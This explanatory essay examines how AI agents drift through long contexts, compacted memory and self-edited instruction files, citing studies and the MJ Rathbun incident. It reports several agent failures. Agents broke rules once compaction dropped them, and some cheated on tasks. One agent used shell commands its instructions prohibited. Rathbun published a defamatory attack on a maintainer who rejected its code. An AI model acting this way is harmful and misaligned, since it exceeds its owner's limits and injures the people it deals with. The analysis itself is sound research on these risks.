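Opinions are easier to compare than character, because an experimenter can ask the same question before and after a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured the change from

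p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c),

where x is the question, y the answer, c the added context and ∅ an empty context. By "belief" they mean only what a model answers or does, and make no claim about an inner conviction.

In the conversations, two models discussed moral dilemmas or requests that raised safety concerns. Either they debated from opposite sides, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the reading test, a model received up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, then answered 51 political questions.

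The researchers measured stated opinions by making the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task with several possible actions, often presented as made-up tools, and another model judged which side its choice supported. The table shows the percentage of stated opinions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading |
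|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 |

Stated opinions and actions often changed by different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in about a quarter of debates but its action in 40%, so an owner who only asked the agent for its views would miss part of the change. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated opinions moved within the first few rounds of persuasion, while changes in action kept growing as conversations got longer.

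These percentages probably overstate how easily a model's opinions move in general. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues picked requests that one model accepted and another refused, which are likely to be borderline cases. A changed answer also doesn't always move towards the view of the partner or text. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated opinions after reading, but its net movement was 7.2 percentage points to the conservative side after conservative texts and 1.4 points to the progressive side after progressive ones. Many of the individual changes must have gone the other way, and some may have occurred only because a model's answers can vary when it is asked the same question twice.

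How a text changes a model's opinions is still unclear. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each political question and found no consistent reduction in the shift, so the general slant of a text seems to be enough to cause it. They also argue that the relevant sentences alone have less effect than the full text, but this wasn't true of Grok 4, which changed its position in 90% of a small set of cases whether it read the full conservative texts or only the 50 most relevant sentences for each question.

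In the experiment, Grok 4 changed its political answers after reading 80,000 words of conservative philosophy in its context window. Jiayi Geng later wrote in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that the change came "after being trained on" the texts, which is misleading, though she also wrote in the same article that the effect needs no parameter updates. The distinction matters because the result would be irrelevant to drift if the model had actually been trained on the texts.

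### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later.

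OpenAI has since reported improvements on its own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models at the time were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen to be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), updates announced in May then improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests or measures must differ, since a rate above 95% could not rise that much. Without the starting rates, an outsider can't tell how often the newer system still fails.

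The best independent evidence comes from Peart, Hafner and Rocher's *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). They worked with three mental health support workers to write a conversation of 21 everyday messages, and sets of five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user makes all five remarks in the last message in one version, and one remark every fifth turn in the other. The versions have the same length and nearly the same wording, so the difference between the replies measures the effect of spreading the remarks out. Two of the support workers decided in advance how strongly a good reply should respond.

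| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The standard was strict, and GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The score covers only the reply to the last message, so a model that suggested help at turn 11 got no credit unless it did so again in that reply. Peart and colleagues tested the bare models with reasoning switched off and without the further instructions and safety filters that a product such as ChatGPT adds.

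These results show a different weakness from the one OpenAI described. Most models offered at least some support when all the remarks appeared together, even after twenty turns of small talk. They did worse when each remark was minor and the final message was mostly about something else, as one would expect if the latest message has the most influence. In a public chat channel, hundreds of messages from other people might separate one person's remarks, which could make the pattern even harder to notice.

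The length of a conversation may have an effect of its own. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted statements into therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared in the transcript. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also documents a decline when users keep pursuing a harmful goal, but its experiments do not separate the effect of length from that of persistence.

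### Whether many partners cancel each other out

Almost all of these experiments use one partner and one session, and the partner is usually another model or a script. A public agent talks with many people, who may influence it in different directions. None of the studies cited here tests whether these influences cancel out.

A small invented model shows what cancellation would and wouldn't achieve. Let z be the agent's distance from its original position on some issue. Each message pushes it one unit up or down, and a share c of the earlier distance carries over:

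zₙ₊₁ = c·zₙ ± 1.

With c = 0.9, a single partner who always pushes upwards moves the agent to 10, while a crowd in which 60% push upwards and 40% push downwards moves it to an average of 2. With an evenly split crowd, the agent's average stays at zero but it still swings by about 2.3 units in either direction, so it is unstable but does not drift. If c is zero, nothing builds up and the agent goes along with whoever wrote last.

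The evidence doesn't settle how large c is. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that c is low for character, because the latest message had such a strong influence. The opinion experiments show that a conversation can affect the answer to the next question, but Geng and colleagues leave open how long such shifts last and whether later conversations reverse them. Their models read conservative and progressive texts in separate runs, so the two kinds of text never appeared in the same context.

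Disagreement might make an agent less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding by Baltaji and colleagues that instructions encouraging debate made agents' personas less stable in groups. The other members of those groups were also models, so it is uncertain whether a crowd of people would have the same effect.

The harness also matters, because opposing influences can only cancel if they reach the same context. OpenClaw gives each session its own history. If two people with opposite views write to the agent in separate sessions, each history contains only one person's messages, and each person could end up talking to a version shifted towards their own side. In a shared channel, the model reads both people's messages.

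An experimenter could test whether opposing influences cancel out by starting four copies of an agent from the same snapshot. The first would receive 100 messages from people on one side of an issue. The second would receive 50 from each side, shuffled together, and the third would receive the same messages as the second, but with all of one side's before the other's. The fourth would receive 100 messages about something else. All four would then answer the same questions and perform the same tasks. If the second copy behaved like the fourth, the influences would have cancelled out. If the third sided with the group whose messages came last, the order of the messages would matter as well as the number from each side.

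## How stored memory changes behaviour

Persistent memory consists of notes and records that the harness brings back in later sessions, so what people tell an agent in one conversation can affect later ones. The agent can remember a regular visitor's name for months, but it can also keep acting on a single misunderstanding for that long.

### From a conversation to a memory and back

Suppose Mara, a visitor to a chat server, tells the agent, "Please don't tag me in announcements, unless they're about the chess club." Five steps have to go right for the agent to follow this request a month later.

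The agent first has to choose to keep the remark, without knowing what will come up later. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "write-before-query barrier". If the agent keeps a joke Mara told but not her request, no later step can recover the request.

Next, the agent or the harness usually summarises what it has selected. If Mara asked not to be tagged except in chess announcements, the summary "Mara doesn't want tags" leaves out the exception, and "Mara: chess announcements" leaves out her request not to be tagged. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists minor details that later questions often depend on, including exact values, units, times, negations and rejected options.

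Storing a note can damage it or other stored notes. The agent might overwrite a correct note, or merge its notes on two people called Mara. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used memory programs and found that they often removed the personal context of a remark and stored it as a general instruction.

The harness then has to retrieve the note at the right moment, often by searching for stored text that resembles the current message. After a few months, hundreds of notes may mention announcements, and Mara's might not be among the few that the search returns.

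Finally, the harness inserts the note into the context, and the model has to use it properly. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya tested a memory system built on the model Qwen3-32B with 500 questions about past conversations. The system sometimes invented an answer even though the correct one was already in the context. It got only 24.9% of the questions right, so a better system may well do this less often.

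A mistake at any of these steps can feed into the next round. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that a wrong conclusion, once stored, can bias every later retrieval, and the next summary may then build on it. Outsiders can also plant false memories that last across sessions.

### What repeated summarising loses

Losses add up when each summary replaces the last. If each pass keeps a random 95% of the details, 0.95ⁿ of the original details remain after n passes: 77% after 5, 60% after 10 and 36% after 20. Someone comparing each summary with the previous one would see only 5% of the details missing.

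Real summaries omit some kinds of instruction more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given an agent 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed left out 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% when a different model judged the summaries. They left out 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. If these rates held for five compactions, 73% of the descriptions would survive but only 11% of the instructions about how to work.

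In a second experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The loss slowed down, since 2.92 rules would have been missing by the tenth summary if each had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first. This may be because the average combines very different models, and those that drop nearly every rule in the first summary have few left to lose later. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

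A lost fact can also come back by accident. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a long session on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which one of the agent's file searches brought ten lost facts back into the context. All ten appeared in the next two summaries and then disappeared again. Late in the session, the agent used shell commands to retrieve the facts from the harness's saved logs, although the instructions for every phase prohibited this.

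Summaries can distort as well as omit. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give an invented example in which "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They propose to measure this kind of change with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. If M_T is the memory after T updates and K is an accurate record of what it should contain, the drift is

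δ = 1 − cos(E(M_T), E(K)),

where E turns a text into its embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, which makes δ zero.

A single number for the whole memory can miss a small change that has large effects. Suppose a memory holds 100 unrelated notes and its embedding is the sum of the notes' embeddings, which are all of equal length and at right angles to one another. Deleting one note lowers the cosine to √0.99, so δ is about 0.005, whether the note held someone's favourite colour or a rule against giving out phone numbers. Adding "never" to an instruction may also change its embedding very little while reversing its meaning. Because δ measures only the stored text, it stays at zero if the memory is accurate but the agent retrieves the wrong note or uses the right one in the wrong place.

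### Rules that disappear in compaction

A summary that omits a rule can change what an agent is willing to do. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) showed this with nine simulated office tasks. In each task the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. All seven models obeyed every time while the rule was in view. After their context had been compacted into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of episodes, from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. When given no rule at all, the models performed the same action 47% of the time.

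The agent broke rules because the summary had left them out. In 81 of the episodes, judged by majority vote of three other models, the agent broke none of the rules that stayed in the summary and 40% of those that didn't. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, GLM-5.1 never broke it.

Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An owner who switches to a cheaper model only for summarising could therefore change how the agent behaves, even though visitors still talk to the same model.

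Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not wiping a live database, by only 6 points. Models learn the general norms in training and keep following them without a reminder. Training doesn't teach them a rule such as "don't repeat what members say in the support channel", and much of what an owner asks of a public agent is of this kind.

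Chen forced the models to write very short summaries, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The summaries kept 88% of the rules when the limit was 300 words, but only 23% when it was 15 words. However, a long-running agent goes through many compactions, and in a separate test violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rules in 59% of episodes after compaction and in 37% without any rule. With 27 episodes in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

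Salle and colleagues' results do not show the same link between losing rules and breaking them. Their agents started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Task scores hardly changed for the two models with the largest context windows, however often compaction occurred. A test that scores only the finished work would therefore not detect the loss.

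Where an owner writes a rule strongly affects how well an agent follows it after compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved, but it raised them by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. In OpenClaw, a rule in AGENTS.md should therefore be safer than one typed into a chat.

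### Fifty sessions of ageing

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, first appeared in May 2026 and tests how memory holds up over a longer period. They divide what they call ageing into four kinds:

- In compression ageing, the agent loses facts as it writes and rewrites its memory.
- In interference ageing, the fact is still there but similar entries crowd it out.
- In revision ageing, the agent answers with an old value after the fact has changed.
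- Maintenance ageing follows an operation on the agent, such as replacing its model.

A later version covers ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A program generates conversations for six settings, including a research assistant, a personal planner and a company knowledge base. The main runs last 50 sessions. At ten checkpoints, the agent answers questions about facts from earlier sessions. A fixed rule marks the answers, so the scores do not depend on another model's judgement.

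These are the results after 50 sessions for some of the systems when GPT-6 Luna both managed the memory and answered the questions:

| Memory system | Facts lost | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| Repeated summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
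| Repeated consolidation | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Systems that kept everything tended to return old values, while those that kept rewriting a short memory stayed up to date but lost facts that had never changed. The model's own notes did well on all three measures, and did even better with Claude Haiku 5.5, which lost 1% of the facts. The same kind of memory lost 76% with the much older GPT-4o-mini.

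A newer model doesn't always preserve stored memory better than an older one. With repeated consolidation, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than in matching runs without the change. Replacing a model isn't drift by the definition used here, but putting the old model back would not recover the facts its successor had deleted.

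To find out which step had failed, Zhu and colleagues asked the agent the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent worked normally. In the second, a perfect search supplied the right entries from its memory. In the third, the agent received the relevant parts of the original conversations. If an agent scored 50%, 70% and 90%, better retrieval would recover 20 points and better memory entries another 20. The remaining 10% would be questions the model answered wrongly despite having the evidence.

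Users may not notice these failures. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked Claude about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and said the other 12 were gone. By contrast, when GPT-4o-mini searched the full history in AgingBench, it rarely said that it did not know the answer, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for only a value. As competing entries accumulated, it increasingly gave another person's value.

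In AgingBench, the agent was less accurate when it had to use a fact, for example to draft an email to "my gym", than when it only had to recite it. Most failed drafts still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them. The benchmark does not measure tone or opinions, so it can't show whether an agent that forgets facts also changes in character.

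### Memories that affect unrelated tasks

An accurate memory can still do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. Dabas and colleagues tested this with MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 scenarios that pair a user's personal habits with professional tasks. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a "quick" and a "comprehensive" check before merging a large product catalogue. The reading habit is irrelevant to that choice, but it can lead the model to pick the quick check.

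The scenarios cover five traits, including impatience, thrift and tolerance of risk, in seven fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each model did each task with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed the trait. The score is the share of critical tool settings for which the model made a worse choice than it did without memories. Across eight models, the score ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that showed the trait and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

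These figures are worst cases because Dabas and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the scenarios and revise them over four attempts to maximise the effect on GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool settings. When the researchers removed this overlap by pairing tasks with memories written for other scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. How often this happens to ordinary users is unknown.

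Real tools can have the same weakness. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 public tools as susceptible. Dabas and colleagues then tried to cause drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those samples are representative, about 14% of all the tools are susceptible, including many that the scan missed.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories pushed the model's activations in the same direction as explicit orders to be hasty or thrifty. The researchers found this direction in much the same way that Lu and colleagues found the assistant axis. Pushing the activations the opposite way restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model therefore seems to treat a personal habit partly as an instruction.

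Neither of the defences tested solved the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the neutral level of 0.07. A separate model that filtered memories before they reached the agent removed every biased one in MEMDRIFT, where personal and professional matters were cleanly separate. But in 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones. A filter could easily miss, for example, that a memory of someone following the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues against eating meat, is relevant to planning their meals.

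### What agents gain from memory

Turning memory off would prevent these failures, but it would also make the agent much less efficient. Krishnan compared two customer-support agents with the same model, instructions and tools, only one of which had persistent memory. The agent with memory used tools 3.7 to 4.9 times more efficiently per ticket, and its lead grew during each session.

The agent without memory still won 75% to 81% of the comparisons in which judges preferred one reply over the other. It stayed apologetic and eager to please, like a new employee, a habit that Krishnan calls "New Guy Syndrome". The agent with memory moved away from this manner as it learned the job, so memory seems to have made it both more efficient and less pleasant to deal with. Scoring each reply separately missed the difference in tone. Krishnan ran only three paired sessions in each of two experiments,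 so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

*Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) reports a similar gain for agents that answered a long series of questions about one Formula 1 database. Late in the series, agents with their earlier work in context needed about one probing query per question, while agents without it needed about four to six. The comparison includes one run with this history for each of two models. Repeatedly compacting the context kept the number of queries low but raised the total cost.

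Both comparisons show gains in efficiency, but not necessarily in consistency. Memory could make an agent more consistent by letting it repeat its earlier answers, but Krishnan's result shows that the agent's manner can change at the same time.

### What limits memory drift

Pinning is the best-tested remedy for lost rules. The harness stores each rule outside the text being compacted and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens each time. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just in the context. But pinning works only for rules that someone can write down, so it would do little to preserve an agent's tone or its sense of how a community likes to be treated.

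An unaltered log preserves details that summaries lose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping such a log from the first run and marking every summary as derived from it. In a small test, *What to Keep, What to Forget* gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a document containing twelve facts. The model recalled 33% to 56% of them when it relied on repeated summaries, and about 95% when the harness searched an archive of the original text.

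Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but no model did better. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The two results may differ because the harness fetched the relevant passage in the first test, whereas in the second the agent had to decide to look for it, and an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to search for it.

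Lam and colleagues propose that the harness should regularly check the memory against such a log. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates can reach T·ε, but with a check every N updates it stays near N·ε. With 1,000 updates and a check after every 20, the limit is 50 times lower. However, the proof assumes that each check repairs the memory almost completely, and this assumption needs testing. The log also includes any false claims that strangers make.

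Labels that record where a memory came from could help an agent weigh it, but the closest tests are discouraging. Chen tried instructions that marked incoming material as untrusted. After ordinary compaction, agents with these instructions broke rules 43% of the time, compared with 40% for agents without them. Such labels can't restore a rule that compaction has removed. In MEMDRIFT's main test, each memory stated the private setting it came from, but the models still applied it to professional work.

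Expiry dates remain largely untested as a defence against drift. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each memory a weight of

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved it, η sets how quickly it fades and κ sets the shape of the decline. The agent drops or archives the memory when w falls below a threshold. With κ = 1 and η = 30 days, a memory has a weight of 0.37 after a month without use. This rule has an awkward consequence, because a false memory that the agent uses every day would never expire, while a safety rule that it needs twice a year would.

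Lam and colleagues also propose a review before writing, in which the harness rejects any new memory that contradicts a protected set of core facts. They have not tested this either. The review might stop the memory "Mara wants to be tagged in everything", but "loves very spicy food" would pass because it doesn't contradict "likes spicy food". They acknowledge that a strict review could also block true updates, such as a user's new address.

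## Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some agents can change their standing instructions as well as their memories. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md includes an instruction for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

A memory, such as the one about Mara's chess club, affects the model's replies only when the harness retrieves it, but the model reads SOUL.md as instructions in every session. Changing one sentence in SOUL.md can therefore affect every later reply, including replies to people who had nothing to do with the change. It can also affect the next edit, because the model follows the current version of the file while deciding how to rewrite it.

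### Three small edits

Suppose an agent answers questions about a piece of software on a public chat server and edits one of its own instructions three times.

| What happens | The instruction afterwards |
|---|---|
| Launch | "Help people patiently, and say when you aren't sure." |
| A visitor complains that every answer is full of qualifications | "Help people patiently, and give clear answers. Mention doubts only when they matter." |
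| The agent gives way to someone who disputes a correct answer, and a third person follows the wrong advice | "Give clear answers, and stand by them when you're right." |
| The same person keeps arguing, and newcomers get confused | "Give clear answers. When someone spreads wrong ones, call them out in public." |

Each edit was a reasonable response to a real problem, but no sensible owner would have launched the agent with the last version of its instructions. The first edit also made the third more likely, because an agent that still had to say when it wasn't sure might have checked whether the other person might be right.

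OpenClaw's default heartbeat wakes an agent 48 times a day. An agent that edited its instruction file on 1% of those occasions would make about 14 edits a month. How far the file moves from the original depends on whether the edits push in the same direction. Sixteen edits of equal size would move it sixteen edits' distance if they all went the same way, but typically only about four if their directions were unrelated, because random steps add up with the square root of their number.

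### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent that may have changed its own file in this way publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. He describes the attack in four posts on The Shamblog, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The agent, called MJ Rathbun on the coding site GitHub, had offered matplotlib a small improvement. The change replaced a slow operation with a faster one in three files, and the agent measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution, and because he had written up this task as an easy start for new programmers. Shambaugh adds that the maintainers later decided the gain was too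 fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent then searched his record of contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% improvement from him. It published an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The article included some made-up details. The agent posted a link to it under the closed request.

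A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the steps the agent took and the lessons it drew, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent planned to watch for Shambaugh's response and to document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights".

The agent soon published an apology, quoted by the blog DeepakNess, in which it promised to do better about reading a project's policies before contributing. The original attack stayed online, but Shambaugh knows of no others. An outburst followed by an apology looks more like instability than drift, although the file behind the outburst could have changed gradually beforehand.

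Shambaugh also reconstructed the agent's GitHub activity. It had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own work, find and fix bugs, answer comments and blog often. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me".

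The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported angry reactions. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

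### What the identity file contained

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md. Readers can see what had changed by comparing it with the lines Shambaugh quotes from OpenClaw's standard file and with *SOUL.md*, a user's copy from March 2026.

| Standard file | Rathbun's file | Evidence about who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake suggests a person |
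| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." | None |
| "Be resourceful before asking." | "Be resourceful." | None |
| No such line | "Don't stand down." | The operator does not know when it appeared |
| No such line | "Champion Free Speech." | The operator does not know when it appeared, but the text after it misspells "amendment" |

The line about free speech shows how hard it is to tell who wrote a given instruction. It contains a misspelling, and language models rarely misspell common words, so a person probably typed at least part of it. But the operator says they do not know where it came from. They mention that the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for agents, where it could have picked up ideas. The file also told the agent to notify the user of any change. If the agent changed the file and followed this instruction, the operator received a notice and forgot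 or ignored it.

The agent later published a description of its setup, including a SOUL.md that matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. It said of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." This does not establish who wrote the file, because an agent cannot recall edits that it did not record.

The file also doesn't fully explain the attack. The instructions in it were to be brief, but the agent wrote two long posts. The agent also broke the file's "only real rule", which began with "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary and contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

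### Three explanations and their evidence

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

Only part of Shambaugh's 75% would involve drift. In one version, the operator wrote a combative file and the agent followed it, so the attack would result from the agent's baseline configuration. In the other, the agent made the file more combative through its own edits, in what Shambaugh calls "a random walk" steered by its starting point and surroundings. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between and gives no separate odds. An equal split would put the probability of self-editing below 40%.

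There is good evidence that software wrote the posts. They came out faster than a person could have researched and written them, and they have many features typical of machine writing, while the operator's statement has spelling errors and a different kind of apostrophe. But this doesn't show who had the idea, because an operator can ask for an attack in ten words and leave the agent to write 1,100. The 59 hours of regular activity don't show it either, because the operator could have sent a message at any point.

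There are no public logs of those messages, and an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. But the quick apology would be odd from someone who wanted to cause trouble, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to become famous. Shambaugh gives two reasons why there may have been no agent at all. There had been no earlier attack of this kind, and Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

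The operator also regularly switched models, so the change in behaviour may not have been drift. The agent might have tolerated one rejection and not another because the operator had switched models within a day while keeping the same instruction file.

A dated history of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared, and Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward. Without it, an experimenter could still test whether the edits mattered by giving several models either the standard file or Rathbun's, putting each through the same rejection many times and counting the attacks. If both files led to attacks equally often, the edits would be a poor explanation, whoever made them. If only Rathbun's file did, it would matter a great deal who wrote it.

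### Void and Strix

The memories of two agents on the social network Bluesky are better documented. The details below come from their builders' accounts and, for Void, partly from text the agent wrote about itself.

Cameron Pfiffer of the agent-memory company Letta built the agent Void. According to the project's guide, *void*, the agent's core consists of three blocks of memory: one for its "evolving personality", one for the people it talks to and one for the current mood of the network. The harness can also start a reflection at set intervals, in which the agent works its recent experiences into daily, monthly and yearly journals. The harness attaches these journals only during reflection, so they don't fill the context the rest of the time.

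Void responds to anyone by default. In *Void* (2025), a self-description from June 2025, when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent names its builder, Pfiffer, as its administrator and states that it follows his directives about its operation and development. Strangers can still supply the experiences it uses to rewrite its personality.

The June description and the later guide have the same core directive, simply to exist, and the same preference for direct, dense explanations. This suggests that Void's self-description stayed fairly stable, even as its builder added a second social network. It is little evidence of how Void treated people, because an agent can copy the same self-description from one month to the next while its replies change.

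Tim Kellogg's Strix keeps its memory blocks in git, which stores every saved version of a file. Kellogg could therefore look up when a line in Strix's persona changed and restore the old one, which Rathbun's operator apparently could not do. *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (Swift, 2026) describes how Strix wakes every two hours, pursues its own research interests and runs experiments on other models while Kellogg sleeps. Strix can add to its log of "wins", which Kellogg calls "synthetic dopamine", but cannot rewrite it. The log might keep Strix from drifting, or it might reinforce whatever Strix happens to count as a success.

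Kellogg compares building Strix to "parenting or psychotherapy". If that is fair, the agent's character depends on continual attention from one person, and its record can't show how an agent with an editable persona would behave without that attention. Neither agent's history includes a comparison with a copy whose persona was fixed.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

It is easier to test how much an edit could, in principle, change. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One control agent used the standard files and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had different SOUL.md files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md. A timer started the sessions, and all thirteen agents followed the same checklist.

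The four personalities were an Oracle that spoke rarely, a talkative Explainer, an argumentative Contrarian and an agreeable Mirror. The researchers measured the average length of posts and comments, the number of question marks and of phrases such as "I disagree" or "however" per sentence, and the number of communities each agent took part in.

| Agent | Words per post or comment | Questions | Contradiction phrases | Communities |
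|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | 9 | 0% | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | 261 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | 84 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 96 | 0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the identity file had the largest effect, while the model and the operating rules had more moderate effects. Length varied 28-fold when the file was changed and about 2.3-fold when the model was changed. But the number of communities varied more between models than between personalities.

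The ranking also depends on how far the researchers varied each factor. They chose personalities to be as different as possible, and an agent with orders to speak rarely will write little on almost any model. The timer's message to the control and the personality agents also included the instruction to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", which the agents in the model comparison did not receive. This reminder probably strengthened the effect of the file, and the control therefore differs from the other models in its prompt as well. With one agent per condition, the researchers also could not measure how much two identical agents would have differed.

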